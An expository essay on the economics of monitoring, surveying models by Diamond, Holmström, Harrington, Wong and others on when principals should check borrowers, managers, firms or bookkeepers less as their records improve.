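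The best borrowers need no check because they have so much to lose. The worst lose little by defaulting or being caught, so a check may not change what they do. If it doesn't, it can only screen out some of the gamblers before they get the money, which is worth less to a lender than deterring them. At the first-period face value, deterring every chooser gains her 0.247 per loan, while catching half of them and investing the money elsewhere gains 0.4 × 0.5 × (1.05 − 0.5 × 1.233) = 0.087.

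That still exceeds the cost of 0.06, but it would not make the loan viable. The half of the choosers the check missed would still gamble, and the lender would need a face value of 1.50 to break even. In other cases, with more safe borrowers or cheaper checks, lenders do screen. Diamond finds that screening can occur in only a limited number of periods, usually early in a borrower's history, and that lenders turn down many new applicants as a result.

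The absence of monitoring is therefore weak evidence of a borrower's quality. If only 5% of new borrowers were choosers and 75% were safe, a lender who let the choosers gamble would break even at 1.05 / 0.875 = 1.20, less than the 1.233 she would need if she monitored. She would monitor no one, even though a quarter of her borrowers were running risky projects. An outsider who saw only that a borrower was unmonitored could not tell whether he had earned it or whether monitoring wasn't worth the cost.

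### When well-rated borrowers need monitoring again

Diamond proves, as part of his Lemma 3, that once a borrower no longer needs monitoring, he will not need it again until near the last period. Each clean period removes more of the risky borrowers, so r keeps falling while V rises, and the condition for playing safe gets easier to meet.

The lemma holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it doesn't justify ending monitoring permanently. Diamond also compares economies with different interest rates and profits, and finds that a good record protects borrowers much less when interest rates are high or business prospects are poor. Future borrowing is then worth less to the chooser, so he has less reason to protect his name, and borrowers with good ratings have to go back to the bank.

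The example is sensitive to this. If the safe return is 5.5% instead of 5%, lenders have to monitor through period 4 as well. At 7%, they must monitor everyone for ever. Even a perfect record is sufficient only if

R ≤ 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 1.06.

A permanent fall of 1% in the returns on all projects has the same effect, because it lowers this limit to 1.049, just below the 1.05 that lenders require. The borrower has done nothing wrong in any of these cases, so a principal who watched only his record would miss the change. In this example the limit starts only slightly above what lenders require, and larger profits would leave a wider margin.

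High rates also shut out the weakest borrowers. At 7%, lenders in the example turn away new pools with more than about 24% risky borrowers, compared with 29% at 5%. Because banks lose their worst customers and regain some of their best, Diamond predicts that the average new bank loan becomes safer in such periods and that its interest rate rises by less than the market rate. These effects come from the change in the mix of customers, though an observer might attribute them to slow or panicky bankers.

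### Near the last period

Choosers also stop playing safe as the final date approaches. In the last period V is zero, so a chooser gambles whether or not anyone checks. If choosers are few and a borrower with a perfect record pays 1.05, he needs a future worth at least 0.35 to play safe without monitoring. His future is worth 0.255 with one period still to come, 0.332 with two and 0.354 with three. He therefore gambles in each of the last three periods, even though his record is at its best then.

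With many choosers, the problem could spread from the last period to earlier ones. In the example, about half of the long-standing clean borrowers are choosers. Lenders who expected them to gamble in the last period would need a repayment of 1.40, or 1.36 with a check, but a safe project returns only 1.30. They would refuse to lend in that period, and lending would then collapse in the earlier periods too, as in the chain-store game.

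Diamond shows that this unravelling stops. For a limited number of periods near the end, some choosers gamble while others play safe, and the resulting defaults reduce the number of choosers until lenders are willing to lend to those who remain. The length of this phase stays bounded however long the relationship lasts, so the calculation for the early periods could ignore it.

### What the model assumes

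The lender can lose no more than the loan and the return she could have earned on it. Every loan is the same size, so a borrower with a good record cannot do more damage than a new one. The model therefore leaves out rare losses much larger than the loan, and the growth in authority that usually comes with trust.

In Diamond's model, a borrower's type never changes. If 4% of good borrowers turned into risky ones each period, the risky share could never fall below 4%. That is already too high for unmonitored lending in the example, so monitoring would never end.

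Monitoring can stop in the model because all lenders see every default, so a chooser who gambles unwatched still has an even chance of defaulting and being exposed. If just one default in ten stayed hidden from later lenders, the threat to a borrower with a perfect record would shrink from 0.375 to about 0.34, below the 0.35 needed to keep him honest without monitoring. The argument for ending checks is therefore weak for a bookkeeper whose thefts surface late or never.

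One default ends a borrower's credit for good. Lenders don't have to commit to this in advance, because in the basic model they would lose money on anyone they knew to be risky or able to choose between safe and risky projects. Diamond notes in the 1989 paper that charging a higher interest rate after a default can have a similar effect to a permanent cut-off. But the punishment has to be severe enough to discourage risky choices, and better monitoring can make it less severe.

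Suppose the check costs 0.02 instead of 0.06. A lender can now lend profitably even to a known chooser, as long as she monitors him, since 1.05 + 0.02 = 1.07 is below the limit of 1.10. A chooser who is caught therefore loses only this period's loan, and afterwards he can borrow at 1.07 forever, which is worth 0.345. A new borrower who keeps a clean record through period 1 has a future worth only 0.301, because lenders still suspect him of being risky. Gambling in period 1 now gives a chooser 0.426 and playing safe gives him 0.412, so he gambles. Lenders who foresee this refuse to lend, although they would have lent if the check had cost 0.06. Diamond describes this effect in general terms: when future monitoring can deal with a known chooser, exposure carries less stigma and today's monitoring deters less.

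Other economists have asked whether lenders should remember defaults for ever. Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, identify conditions under which restricting access to records of old defaults makes people better off. According to a 2008 draft of the paper, forgetting weakens the punishment for failure but gives a borrower who has failed a reputation worth protecting again. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2024), in *Memory and Markets*, find that when types change and the average seller is of low quality, unlimited records eventually cause trade to break down, and that hiding some information can keep it going.

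Diamond's lenders also live for only one period, so none of them has a reason to protect a borrower's reputation. A real bank may have such a reason. In *A Theory of Zombie Lending* (Hu and Varas, 2021), a bank privately learns over time whether a project is good or bad, while outside investors see only how long the bank has kept lending. At first the bank closes projects it finds to be bad, so the remaining borrowers' reputations improve. Once they are close to qualifying for market finance, the bank renews bad loans too, because new investors will soon repay it and take over the risk. Keeping such borrowers alive is usually called *zombie lending*. *Do zombies rise when interest rates fall* (2025) cites evidence of this pattern among listed US firms.

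If learning is costly, the bank in this model stops investigating even before it starts to hide bad news, since it gains nothing from finding a bad project that it would not close. The relationship with the bank improves the average borrower at first, but the final periods before the borrower moves to unmonitored finance include no real checks, so they add nothing to the evidence investors rely on.

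## Career concerns: why effort can fall once ability is known

Diamond's borrower has more to lose with every year without a default, so his lenders can eventually stop monitoring him. But an employee who works hard to show his ability has less reason to do so once his employer is sure of it, because another good year would hardly change her opinion.

Economists use the term "career concerns" for an agent's motive to work hard now so that others will think him able later. Eugene Fama suggested in 1980 that this motive could make incentive contracts for managers unnecessary. Bengt Holmström developed the idea in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982, reprinted 1999) but reached a less optimistic conclusion. Gibbons (1996) summarises it in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*: managers typically work too hard in their early years and not hard enough later.

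### The weight of one more year

In Holmström's model, a year's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the agent, knows the agent's ability at the start. Employers think it follows a normal distribution with mean m and precision h (one divided by the variance), so a higher h means they are more certain. Luck averages zero and has precision k. Employers compete for the agent, so each year they pay him in advance what they expect him to produce, which is m plus the effort they expect.

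At the end of the year they subtract the expected effort from his output. The remainder, z, is ability plus luck, and Bayes' rule gives

new m = (h × m + k × z) / (h + k).

The new observation therefore gets a weight of k / (h + k). Each year adds k to h, so the weight keeps falling. If employers initially know as much about him as they would learn from one year's output (h = k), the weight is 1/2 in year 1, 1/3 in year 2 and 1/(t + 1) in year t.

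Effort falls with it. One more unit of output in year t raises his pay by 1/(t + 1) the next year, by 1/(t + 2) the year after, and so on, as newer results dilute the old one. If he values next year at β times this year, the extra unit is worth

β/(t + 1) + β²/(t + 2) + β³/(t + 3) + …

to him, and he works until another unit of effort costs him that much. Suppose effort a costs him a²/2. He then chooses a equal to the sum above, while the efficient level, at which another unit costs exactly what it produces, is 1. The table uses β = 0.9. Its last two columns let ability change over time, a case discussed below.

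| Year | Weight, fixed ability | Effort, fixed ability | Weight, changing ability | Effort, changing ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The agent never retires in this example, so his effort falls from 1.56 to 0.32 entirely because of what employers have learned about his ability. His first-year effort doesn't mislead them, because they expect 1.56 and subtract it from his output when they estimate his ability. But if he did one unit less, they would attribute the shortfall to lower ability and pay him less for years, so he exerts the effort they expect.

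Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, found that Holmström's formula for fixed ability started the sum one year too early and so counted a wage the agent had already received. In the example, the uncorrected formula would give first-year effort of 2.56. The correction does not change the pattern of effort over time.

### Ability that keeps changing

The record never settles if ability itself drifts. Suppose it shifts at random each year, with a variance one-twentieth that of luck. Old results then go out of date about as fast as new ones arrive, and the weight on the latest year levels off at w = 0.2. Effort levels off at

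β × w / (1 − β × (1 − w)) = 0.18 / 0.28 = 0.64.

When ability changes over time, the agent works less at first than he would if it were fixed, because this year's output is weaker evidence of what he will be worth later. From year 7 on he works more than he would with fixed ability, because the market never becomes certain of his ability. Unnoticed changes of ownership kept Mailath and Samuelson's competent firms working for much the same reason.

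Drift in ability does not sustain the effort of an agent who is about to leave. In this example, his effort is 0.52 with five more years of pay ahead of him, 0.18 with one, and zero in his last year.

### Bonuses for people with little left to prove

Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, ask how an employer should respond to this fall in effort. They add a bonus tied to output and look for the contract that provides the best total incentive from the bonus and the career motive combined. The bonus should grow as the career motive fades, so it should be largest for people close to retirement.

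A two-period example shows the size of the effect. Ability and luck each have a variance of 1, there is no discounting, and the manager's coefficient of risk aversion is 0.5. In the second period, the best bonus is 4/7 of output, and his salary covers the other 3/7 of what employers expect him to produce. Each unit he produces in the first period raises their estimate of his ability by half a unit, so his career motive in that period is 3/14 per unit of output. The best total incentive for the first period, combining bonus and career motive, is 5/14 per unit, which leaves a bonus of only 1/7.

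The career motive explains only part of the gap between 1/7 and 4/7. *Gibbons Murphy (1992)*, a set of study notes on the published paper, gives two more reasons for the small early bonus. Employers know less about the manager early on, so a bonus exposes him to more risk, and he also wants some insurance against turning out to have little ability.

Gibbons and Murphy find support for their prediction in how chief executives' pay moves with their companies' stock-market performance, and Gibbons mentions similar evidence on venture capitalists. These pay patterns fit the idea that boards expect effort to fade and act accordingly, but they do not show how much effort would fade if boards did nothing.

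Some evidence on conduct suggests the opposite. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* reports that spending on research and development and on advertising tended to be highest in executives' last years in office. This contradicts the paper's starting hypothesis that bonuses based on accounting profits lead executives to cut investment in those years, since they will be gone before it pays off. Departing executives evidently do not always neglect the future, whether because their contracts compensate for the short horizon or because they care about the firm.

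### Surer of the agent, less able to move him

A long record thus gives the principal more information about the agent's ability but removes one of the agent's reasons to work hard. Which effect is stronger depends on why the agent was working hard before.

An agent may do some of the work because he likes it or takes pride in it. Heinsalu allows for this in a technical remark. If effort has no marginal cost to the agent up to some level, his effort falls towards that level rather than zero as the career motive disappears.

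Take two groups of bookkeepers, with the same spread of ability in each. The ambitious ones follow the fixed-ability column of the table. The others put in 0.8 every year, whoever is looking, and don't care about promotion. Suppose the employer knows which group each belongs to, and in each group she looks only at those whose records place them above average. (In year 1 there are no records, so she looks at everyone.) With average ability set to zero, their expected output is:

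| Year | Average ability | Output, ambitious | Output, steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.56 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.80 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 1.58 |

For the ambitious group, the benefit of learning about ability outweighs the loss from falling effort for one year. After that, the employer has learned most of what she can about ability, while effort keeps falling. For the steady group, a longer record is always good news, though it adds very little after year 10.

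An employer who could not tell the groups apart, and so expected 0.8 from everybody, would credit an ambitious bookkeeper's extra output to talent. After four years she would overrate his ability by about 0.3, nearly a third of a standard deviation. So part of the record that earns him her trust comes from a motive to work hard that will weaken once she trusts him.

A proven agent may also have distorted his early record. *Learning through a Smokescreen* reports that chief executives distort their companies' reported earnings most in their early years in the job and steadily less afterwards. Distortion is associated with higher pay early on and lower pay later, when boards know more about the executive. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns that career incentives can be so strong that they produce wasteful pandering. They can also direct effort towards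 whatever superiors see. Firms can weaken these incentives by basing raises and promotions on seniority.

These results change the case for monitoring. Under the one-period rule, each clean month made a check less valuable because there was less harm to prevent. Suppose instead that a check halves the variance of luck, making a year's output a better guide to ability, and that the employer announces it at the start of that year. That year's output will then affect her opinion more, so the agent works harder. In year 1, his effort rises from 1.56 to 2.46. The extra effort is wasteful because he was already above the efficient level of 1. In year 10, his effort rises from 0.53 to 0.99, almost exactly the efficient level.

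The check also speeds up learning, which lowers his effort in later years. After allowing for that, a single check changes output minus his disutility of effort by about −1.0 in year 1, +0.03 in year 10 and +0.11 in year 20. These figures leave out the cost of the check and any use the employer makes of knowing his ability, such as giving him a better-suited job. That use is the usual argument for watching newcomers closely, and it may well outweigh the wasted effort. But on motivation alone, the employer in this example should check the veteran and not the newcomer. The benefit eventually fades, because after a long enough record even a precise finding barely changes her estimate of his ability.

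A principal has good grounds to check an agent less as his record grows if results depend mostly on his ability, or if he would do the work properly anyway. If results depend on effort he was making to impress her, she has poor grounds for checking less and needs something to replace the career motive, such as a bonus, an occasional announced check, or a new task at which he has yet to prove himself.

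### When results improve as reputation falls

In Holmström's model, an agent's effort depends on the length of his record, not its quality. A brilliant manager and a poor one work equally hard if each has a ten-year record. The relation is more complicated when the agent knows his own type and the principal can end the relationship.

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor and a startup that knows whether it is worth funding. A worthy startup produces good performance reports on average without doing anything special. An unworthy one can imitate it, at a cost, by inflating its numbers. The investor occasionally gets a chance to pull out, and does so if the startup's reputation is below a cutoff.

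An unworthy startup that cares little about the future never imitates a worthy one. A patient unworthy startup imitates most when its reputation is at the cutoff, and not at all when its reputation is very good or very bad. To illustrate, suppose the cutoff is 0.5, a worthy startup's reports average 1, and an unworthy one's average 0 without imitation. Suppose also that imitation closes the following share of that gap.

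| Reputation | Imitation by an unworthy startup | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.44 |

As reputation falls from 0.9 to 0.5, expected performance first drops and then recovers completely. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest this may be why startups such as Theranos and Luckin Coffee delivered impressive figures shortly before investors withdrew. The recovery does not benefit the investor, whose payoff depends only on what kind of startup she has funded, whereas the extra effort in Holmström's model does produce output.

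More accurate reports do not necessarily help the investor. If she can pull out at short notice, an unworthy startup responds to more accurate reports by imitating a worthy one more aggressively, since the reports would otherwise expose it quickly. When the reports have almost no noise, she does no better than she would without them. If she can rarely pull out, the startup has less reason to imitate, and more accurate reports bring her close to learning its type at once. She can therefore benefit from delays in her own decisions.

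The investor in this model gets the reports for free, so she never has to decide whether to keep reading them. A principal who had to pay for reports would be most tempted to stop when the agent's reputation is excellent. That is also when an unworthy agent has stopped pretending, so his results would differ most clearly from a worthy agent's.

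## Inspection schedules a principal would commit to in advance

An investor in a startup reads its reports to learn what kind of company she has funded. A pollution regulator may already know that a factory will obey a rule when obeying is cheaper than breaking it, so she inspects to make obeying the cheaper choice. In the models below, the principal announces a schedule of checks and keeps to it, even though the agent's good behaviour tempts her to skip them, as it tempted Diamond's lenders. Checking good performers less often can still make sense in these models, but only if the prospect of fewer checks improves conduct.

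### Two groups of firms

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time although regulators rarely punished violations. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, repeats one of his examples: Connecticut found about 800 violations in an average year and penalised 21 of them, by $221 on average. (The compliance may have been partly an illusion, since regulators count a firm as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.)

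The agency in Harrington's model divides firms into a lenient group, which it seldom inspects, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A firm that fails an inspection in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and has some chance of moving back when it passes an inspection there. Fines cannot exceed a legal maximum.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tests the model in a laboratory, with numbers chosen for convenience. The agency inspects with probability 0.2 and a fine of 50 in the lenient group, and with probability 0.5 and a fine of 300 in the strict one. A firm that passes inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient group with probability 0.9, and every firm values the next period at 0.9 times the current one. Students responded less sharply than the model predicts.

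A firm that always violates expects to pay 150 a period in the strict group, which is worth 1,500 over its whole future. If it starts in the lenient group, the same calculation gives 1,000. A place in the lenient group is therefore worth 500 to it. Complying in the strict group avoids the expected fine of 150 and gives the firm a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of returning, so it complies there if its cost of doing so is at most

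150 + 0.9 × 0.45 × 500 = 352.5.

The formula for this figure comes from Friesen (2001), *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. The threshold is higher than the largest fine, so a firm may spend 340 to comply when it could pay a fine of 300 instead. If passing an inspection returned a firm to the lenient group only one time in ten, the threshold would be 172.5.

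In the lenient group, though, the firm complies only if its cost is below the expected fine of 0.2 × 50 = 10. A firm with a cost of 200 violates while it is in the lenient group, gets caught, complies in the strict group until an inspection releases it, and then violates again. It complies in 31% of periods, all of them in the strict group, so its membership of the lenient group is a sign of violation rather than good conduct.

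Friesen also shows that using two groups has no advantage if the agency wants full compliance. A firm that always complies pays the same in both groups, so moving it from one to the other is no punishment. To make it comply in the lenient group, the expected fine there must at least equal its cost of complying. If that cost is 200 and the top fine is 300, the agency must inspect two times out of three, just as it would with a single group.

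### What the scheme saves

The scheme used in the laboratory is not the cheapest one. If the cost of 200, the top fine of 300 and the 31% compliance rate stay fixed, the agency can choose everything else. It could pick 31 firms in every 100, inspect them with probability 2/3 forever, and never inspect the rest. The table compares this with the two-group schemes.

| Scheme | Lenient group | Strict group | Inspections per 100 firms per period |
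|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent division | no inspections | 67% inspected, no way out | 20.5 |
| Harrington's rule | 5% inspected, no fine, violators move | 39% inspected, 29% of those that pass return | 15.5 |
| Friesen's rule | no inspections, 13% move at random | 30% inspected, all that pass return | 9.2 |

Friesen's rule is cheapest because the agency ignores what firms do in the lenient group. It already expects them to violate there, so an inspection would only confirm this. The rule deters violations only by requiring firms to pass an inspection before they can leave the strict group. A firm earns lighter treatment with a good record, but the agency can end that treatment without finding a violation.

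At these costs, her rule cannot achieve more than about 68% compliance, because firms released from the strict group cannot return to it until the following period. Harrington's rule works for some higher targets.

### When compliance costs differ

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold when those costs are uncertain and privately known.

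The example shows how they can fail. Suppose half the firms have a cost of 180 and half a cost of 220, and the agency uses the settings in the table, which suit a cost of 200. The higher-cost firms never comply. Once in the strict group, they stay there, and the agency keeps inspecting 39% of them every period. Compliance halves to 15%, while inspections rise from 15.5 to 27 per 100 firms. The permanent division would also achieve 15% compliance, with only 20.5 inspections per 100 firms.

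The agency can fix this by designing for a compliance cost of 220, which restores 31% compliance with about 17 inspections per 100 firms. But it has to know that no firm's cost is higher than 220. It also loses compliance from firms that could comply cheaply. A firm with a cost of 20 would always comply if the agency spread 15.5 inspections evenly over 100 firms and fined every violator 300. Under Harrington's rule, which has no fine in the lenient group, the same firm violates whenever it is in that group.

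Harrington and Jon Harford pointed out in 1991 that there is a loss even when firms are identical. At any moment some firms are cleaning up and others are not, which usually costs more than having all of them clean up a little.

Harford finds in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* that sorting firms into two groups can still lower social cost when inspectors make errors. Greenberg's 1984 tax model is harsher and adds a third group that no offender ever leaves. This can deter strongly, but Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes wrongly find a compliant firm in violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group.

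In *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox*, Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman suggest another answer to Harrington's puzzle, which is that regulators tolerate violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose compliance costs a firm 15 in each of two areas and the top fine is 10. If the agency enforces strictly in both, the firm complies in neither, because 20 in fines is cheaper than 30 in compliance costs. If the agency offers to overlook one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm complies there, spending 15 to avoid 20 in fines. Leniency towards a firm would then be no evidence about its record in the area the agency overlooks.

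### Lighter monitoring as a reward

The threat of being placed in the strict group has no effect on a firm that always complies, because inspections don't burden it. But many inspections do take up the agent's time or disrupt its work. Varas and colleagues remark that a regulator may then use the frequency of inspections as an incentive, inspecting good performers less and bad ones more.

Suppose compliance costs a firm 100, the fine for a violation is 300, and each inspection disrupts the firm's business at a cost of 60. If the agency treats all firms alike, it must inspect a third of them each period to get full compliance. If it instead inspects known violators every period, and gives them a one-in-ten chance of release from this schedule each time they pass, it can cut inspections of all other firms to 19% and every firm will still comply. The agency therefore has a good reason to inspect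 firms with clean records less often, even though it has learned nothing about their character.

Employment gives the principal a stronger threat, because she can dismiss the agent. If shirking saves him 1 and he would lose his continuation value, V, if dismissed, he will work as long as shirking raises his chance of dismissal by at least 1/V, which is 20% when V is 5 and 5% when V is 20. If V rises with good results, the principal can deter shirking with a lower chance of catching it.

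In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2023) works out the best schedule for a principal who can choose any kind of check, when more precise checks cost more. The wage is fixed, and she must keep the agent working for as long as she employs him. Her best policy is to look for a single piece of damaging evidence and dismiss him as soon as she finds it. An agent who works can also produce such evidence by bad luck, but one who shirks produces it more often.

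Let λ be the rate at which a working agent triggers dismissal, and L the number of times more often a shirker does so. Let W be the agent's continuation value, expressed as a steady yearly income, k the yearly cost of his effort, and r the discount rate. He is just willing to work when

λ × (L − 1) × W = r × k.

The principal makes W, the agent's stake in the job, grow over time. She can raise the risk of dismissal slightly now and offset it with a safer job later, leaving the agent as well off as before. Once he has the safer job, he loses more if dismissed, so she can check him less often. She also has a reason to buy better evidence, because every dismissal, deserved or not, now has larger consequences.

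The following example assumes a wage of 2, an effort cost of 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year. The cost of checks is based on relative entropy, a common measure of information and Wong's leading case. Profits are set so that, on the first day, an agent who shirks is three times as likely to trigger dismissal as one who works.

| Years in the job | Yearly dismissal rate if he works | Yearly dismissal rate if he shirks | Cost of checks as a share of profit |
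|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 13.7% | 54% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 11.9% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 10.6% | 70% |

After twenty years, an agent who works is about fifteen times less likely to lose his job in a given year than he was at the start. For a shirker, the risk falls by less than half. The veteran benefits mainly from fewer false alarms, which the principal achieves through more precise checks that take a growing share of her profit. Wong proves that monitoring costs must eventually rise in this way. The schedule therefore gives little reason to spend less on monitoring experienced agents, although an outsider who counted only dismissals might think the principal had relaxed her monitoring.

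A third of the agents who always work eventually lose their jobs, and the rest keep them forever. A more profitable job starts further down the table, because the principal has more to lose by dismissing a good worker. If she and the agent become twice as patient, everything in the table happens at half the speed and neither gains. In models where signals are free, by contrast, a patient principal can get close to the best possible outcome.

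The principal may need to bind herself to this schedule because, when monitoring is expensive, she would eventually prefer to dismiss a blameless veteran, since checking him costs more than he earns her. She is never tempted to do this if monitoring is cheap, as in the example.

### Tenure as payment

Wong then lets the principal keep an agent on without requiring him to work. The principal's best scheme now begins with a trial period of fixed length, during which her checks again become rarer and more precise. In one version, she dismisses the agent if she finds damaging evidence during the trial, and otherwise gives him tenure at the end. In another, she searches steadily for both good and bad evidence after the trial, and gives him tenure if she finds good evidence or dismisses him if she finds bad. In Wong's numerical results, the first version does better when effort and monitoring are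 expensive, and the second does better when they are cheaper.

In this model, a tenured agent shirks for the rest of his career. The principal stops checking him because he no longer does any work to check, and both of them knew this from the start. Tenure is his reward for the effort he made during the trial. A principal who copied the schedule expecting the effort to continue would be making a serious mistake.

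### When bad luck brings the monitor back

A good record need not end monitoring permanently. Chen, Sun and Xiao (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, study an agent whose care makes accidents less frequent but cannot eliminate them. In one of their examples, an outside firm maintains a bank's computer systems, and the bank's own staff occasionally work alongside it. The agent has limited liability, so the principal can withhold future pay but cannot collect damages.

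Suppose neglect saves the agent $1,000 a month and raises the average number of breakdowns from 0.3 to 0.5 a month. To make care worthwhile, each breakdown must reduce his expected future pay by at least $1,000 / 0.2 = $5,000. If that pay is worth $12,000, two breakdowns in quick succession reduce it to $2,000. A third could not reduce it by another $5,000, so the principal can no longer rely on the threat of lost pay and has to watch him directly.

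The principal starts monitoring when the agent's expected pay falls below a threshold and stops when it has climbed back. Breakdowns while she is monitoring do not count against him, because she can see that he is taking care. After a long enough run without breakdowns, his expected pay reaches a ceiling and she starts paying him. If monitoring is cheap enough, she monitors all the time and never has to promise him anything beyond his costs.

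Under this contract, the principal reduces monitoring after good results and restores it after bad ones. She learns nothing about the agent from a breakdown, because she knows throughout that he has been careful. She resumes monitoring because he has too little left to lose. The contract includes this rule from the first day, whereas a delegation ratchet has no such rule.

### Schedules that do not relax

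In other models a good record does not reduce checking at all. Varas and colleagues study a firm whose quality switches randomly between high and low, though effort makes high quality more likely. The public learns the firm's quality only from inspections, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. There are no fines. The principal wants full effort at all times.

Effort today helps the firm only if its quality is still high at the next inspection. If that inspection is τ years away, the firm discounts its benefit by e^(−(r + λ)τ), where r is now the firm's discount rate and λ the rate at which quality changes. It makes the effort if the expected value of this factor is always at least

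q = k(r + λ) / λ,

where k is again the cost of effort. In one of their illustrations r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, so q = 0.22.

If inspections fall on fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack just after an inspection, when the next is furthest off. To keep it from slacking then, the principal must inspect at least every 16.5 months. For most of that time, the firm has more incentive than it needs. If she inspects at random instead, with the same chance every day, the firm's incentive stays constant and one inspection every 39 months on average is enough.

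Random inspection at a constant rate is the cheapest way to maintain effort. The rate does not depend on the results of past inspections. High quality is worth the same to the firm whatever its reputation, so the firm needs the same incentive after ten good inspections as after one. The firm keeps working because its quality changes, just as the agent in Holmström's model keeps working because ability drifts.

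Fixed reviews are better when the principal mainly wants information, for example to find a safety hazard or to help parents choose a school. Just after an inspection, she knows the firm's quality and would learn nothing from another visit. A visit becomes more valuable as her knowledge goes out of date, so she should wait until it is worth the cost. Fixed reviews are also better when inspections are cheap, because the inspections she makes for information are then frequent enough to maintain the firm's effort.

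When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a holiday from inspection of fixed length. When the holiday ends, the principal inspects some firms at once and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection. In the example, if the holiday lasts six months, she must inspect 21% of firms when it ends and then 31% of the pool per year. Firms that did badly also get a holiday, because their results are just as recent.

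Varas and colleagues find two reasons to inspect good performers less. First, information may matter more when quality is poor, which could explain why British inspectors visit the best schools less often. Second, when news of failures can reach the principal without an inspection, firms with good reputations have more to lose from it, so the best inspection rate falls as reputation rises. If fines were unlimited, a tiny chance of inspection and an enormous fine would be enough to secure full effort.

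### Monitoring that rises and falls

Chen and colleagues also describe a 2016 model by Tomasz Piskorski and Mark Westerfield, in which an agent's results fluctuate continuously and the principal chooses how often to make random checks on him. She may dismiss him if she finds him shirking. The checks allow her to tie his pay less closely to his results, so a run of bad luck is less likely to force a costly dismissal.

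In this model, monitoring intensity can both rise and fall as past performance improves, possibly because of two opposing effects. An agent with poor results is close to dismissal, so protecting him from bad luck is especially valuable. But he also has little left to lose if a check catches him, so each check deters him less. Always checking less after good results could therefore be a mistake at some levels of past performance.

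Lending contracts have a similar complication. In models that build on Robert Townsend's work from 1979, a borrower knows his income, but the lender must pay to verify it. A simple contract sets a fixed repayment of, say, 80. If the borrower pays 80, the lender does not check his accounts. If he says he cannot, she checks them and takes whatever income she finds. The check is triggered by the current report, so a borrower with a perfect history gets the same check as anyone else who fails to pay.

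Over a longer relationship, the lender can also punish bad reports by offering worse terms later. *Costly monitoring, dynamic incentives, and default* (2015) finds that the lender uses checks to limit how much the borrower's history affects his treatment, and so avoids ending a relationship still worth having. The chance of a check may rise or fall as the contract promises the borrower more, because a more valuable relationship deters false reports better but also gives the lender more to preserve by checking.

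### The schedules compared

The table covers the models in which the principal designs the checks. "Good performance" means passed inspections or, where there are none, good results.

| Model | Reason for checking | What good performance does to checking | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington's two groups | Deter violations when fines are limited | Lowers it after a passed inspection in the strict group | Identical firms with known costs, and a target below full compliance |
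| Friesen's random targeting | The same, with as few inspections as possible | Ends it after a passed inspection, until the agency picks the firm again at random | The agency accepts violations in the lenient group |
| Wong, continuous effort | Deter shirking through dismissal | Makes damaging evidence rarer but more precise, at a cost that eventually rises | The agent's future in the job becomes more valuable |
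| Wong, with tenure | Obtain effort during a trial period | Can end it altogether | The principal accepts permanent shirking as payment |
| Chen and colleagues | Ensure care when the agent has too little pay left to lose | Stops it, until further accidents bring it back | Limited liability, and accidents that care cannot rule out |
| Varas and colleagues, incentives | Maintain effort through reputation | Nothing | Quality keeps changing and is worth the same to the firm at any reputation |
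| Varas and colleagues, information | Learn current quality | Pauses it until the next review, as bad performance also does | Knowledge goes out of date |
| Piskorski and Westerfield | Rely less on performance pay and avoid costly dismissals | Can raise or lower it | Checks and performance pay can replace each other |
| *Costly monitoring, dynamic incentives, and default* | Verify reports and preserve the relationship | Can raise or lower it | Only the borrower sees his income, and the lender can also punish through later terms |

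## Why monitoring that has been cut may not come back

Under the contract that Chen and colleagues describe, monitoring returns after bad results. Updating by Bayes' rule has the same effect, since one harmful entry makes it worthwhile to review the bookkeeper again. For cuts in monitoring to become permanent, something else has to keep monitoring down after bad news or keep the bad news from arriving.

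### Unchecked work produces no evidence

Suppose the harm a bad bookkeeper does stays hidden unless a review finds it. As before, he does $10,000 of harm in a fifth of months, a review costs $100 and catches harm 80% of the time, and the chance that an employer's bookkeeper is bad starts at 25%. An employer who considers only the current month stops reviewing after ten clean reviews, when the chance that her bookkeeper is bad has fallen to 1 in 18. She then can't see any harm he does, so nothing he does can lead her to start reviewing again.

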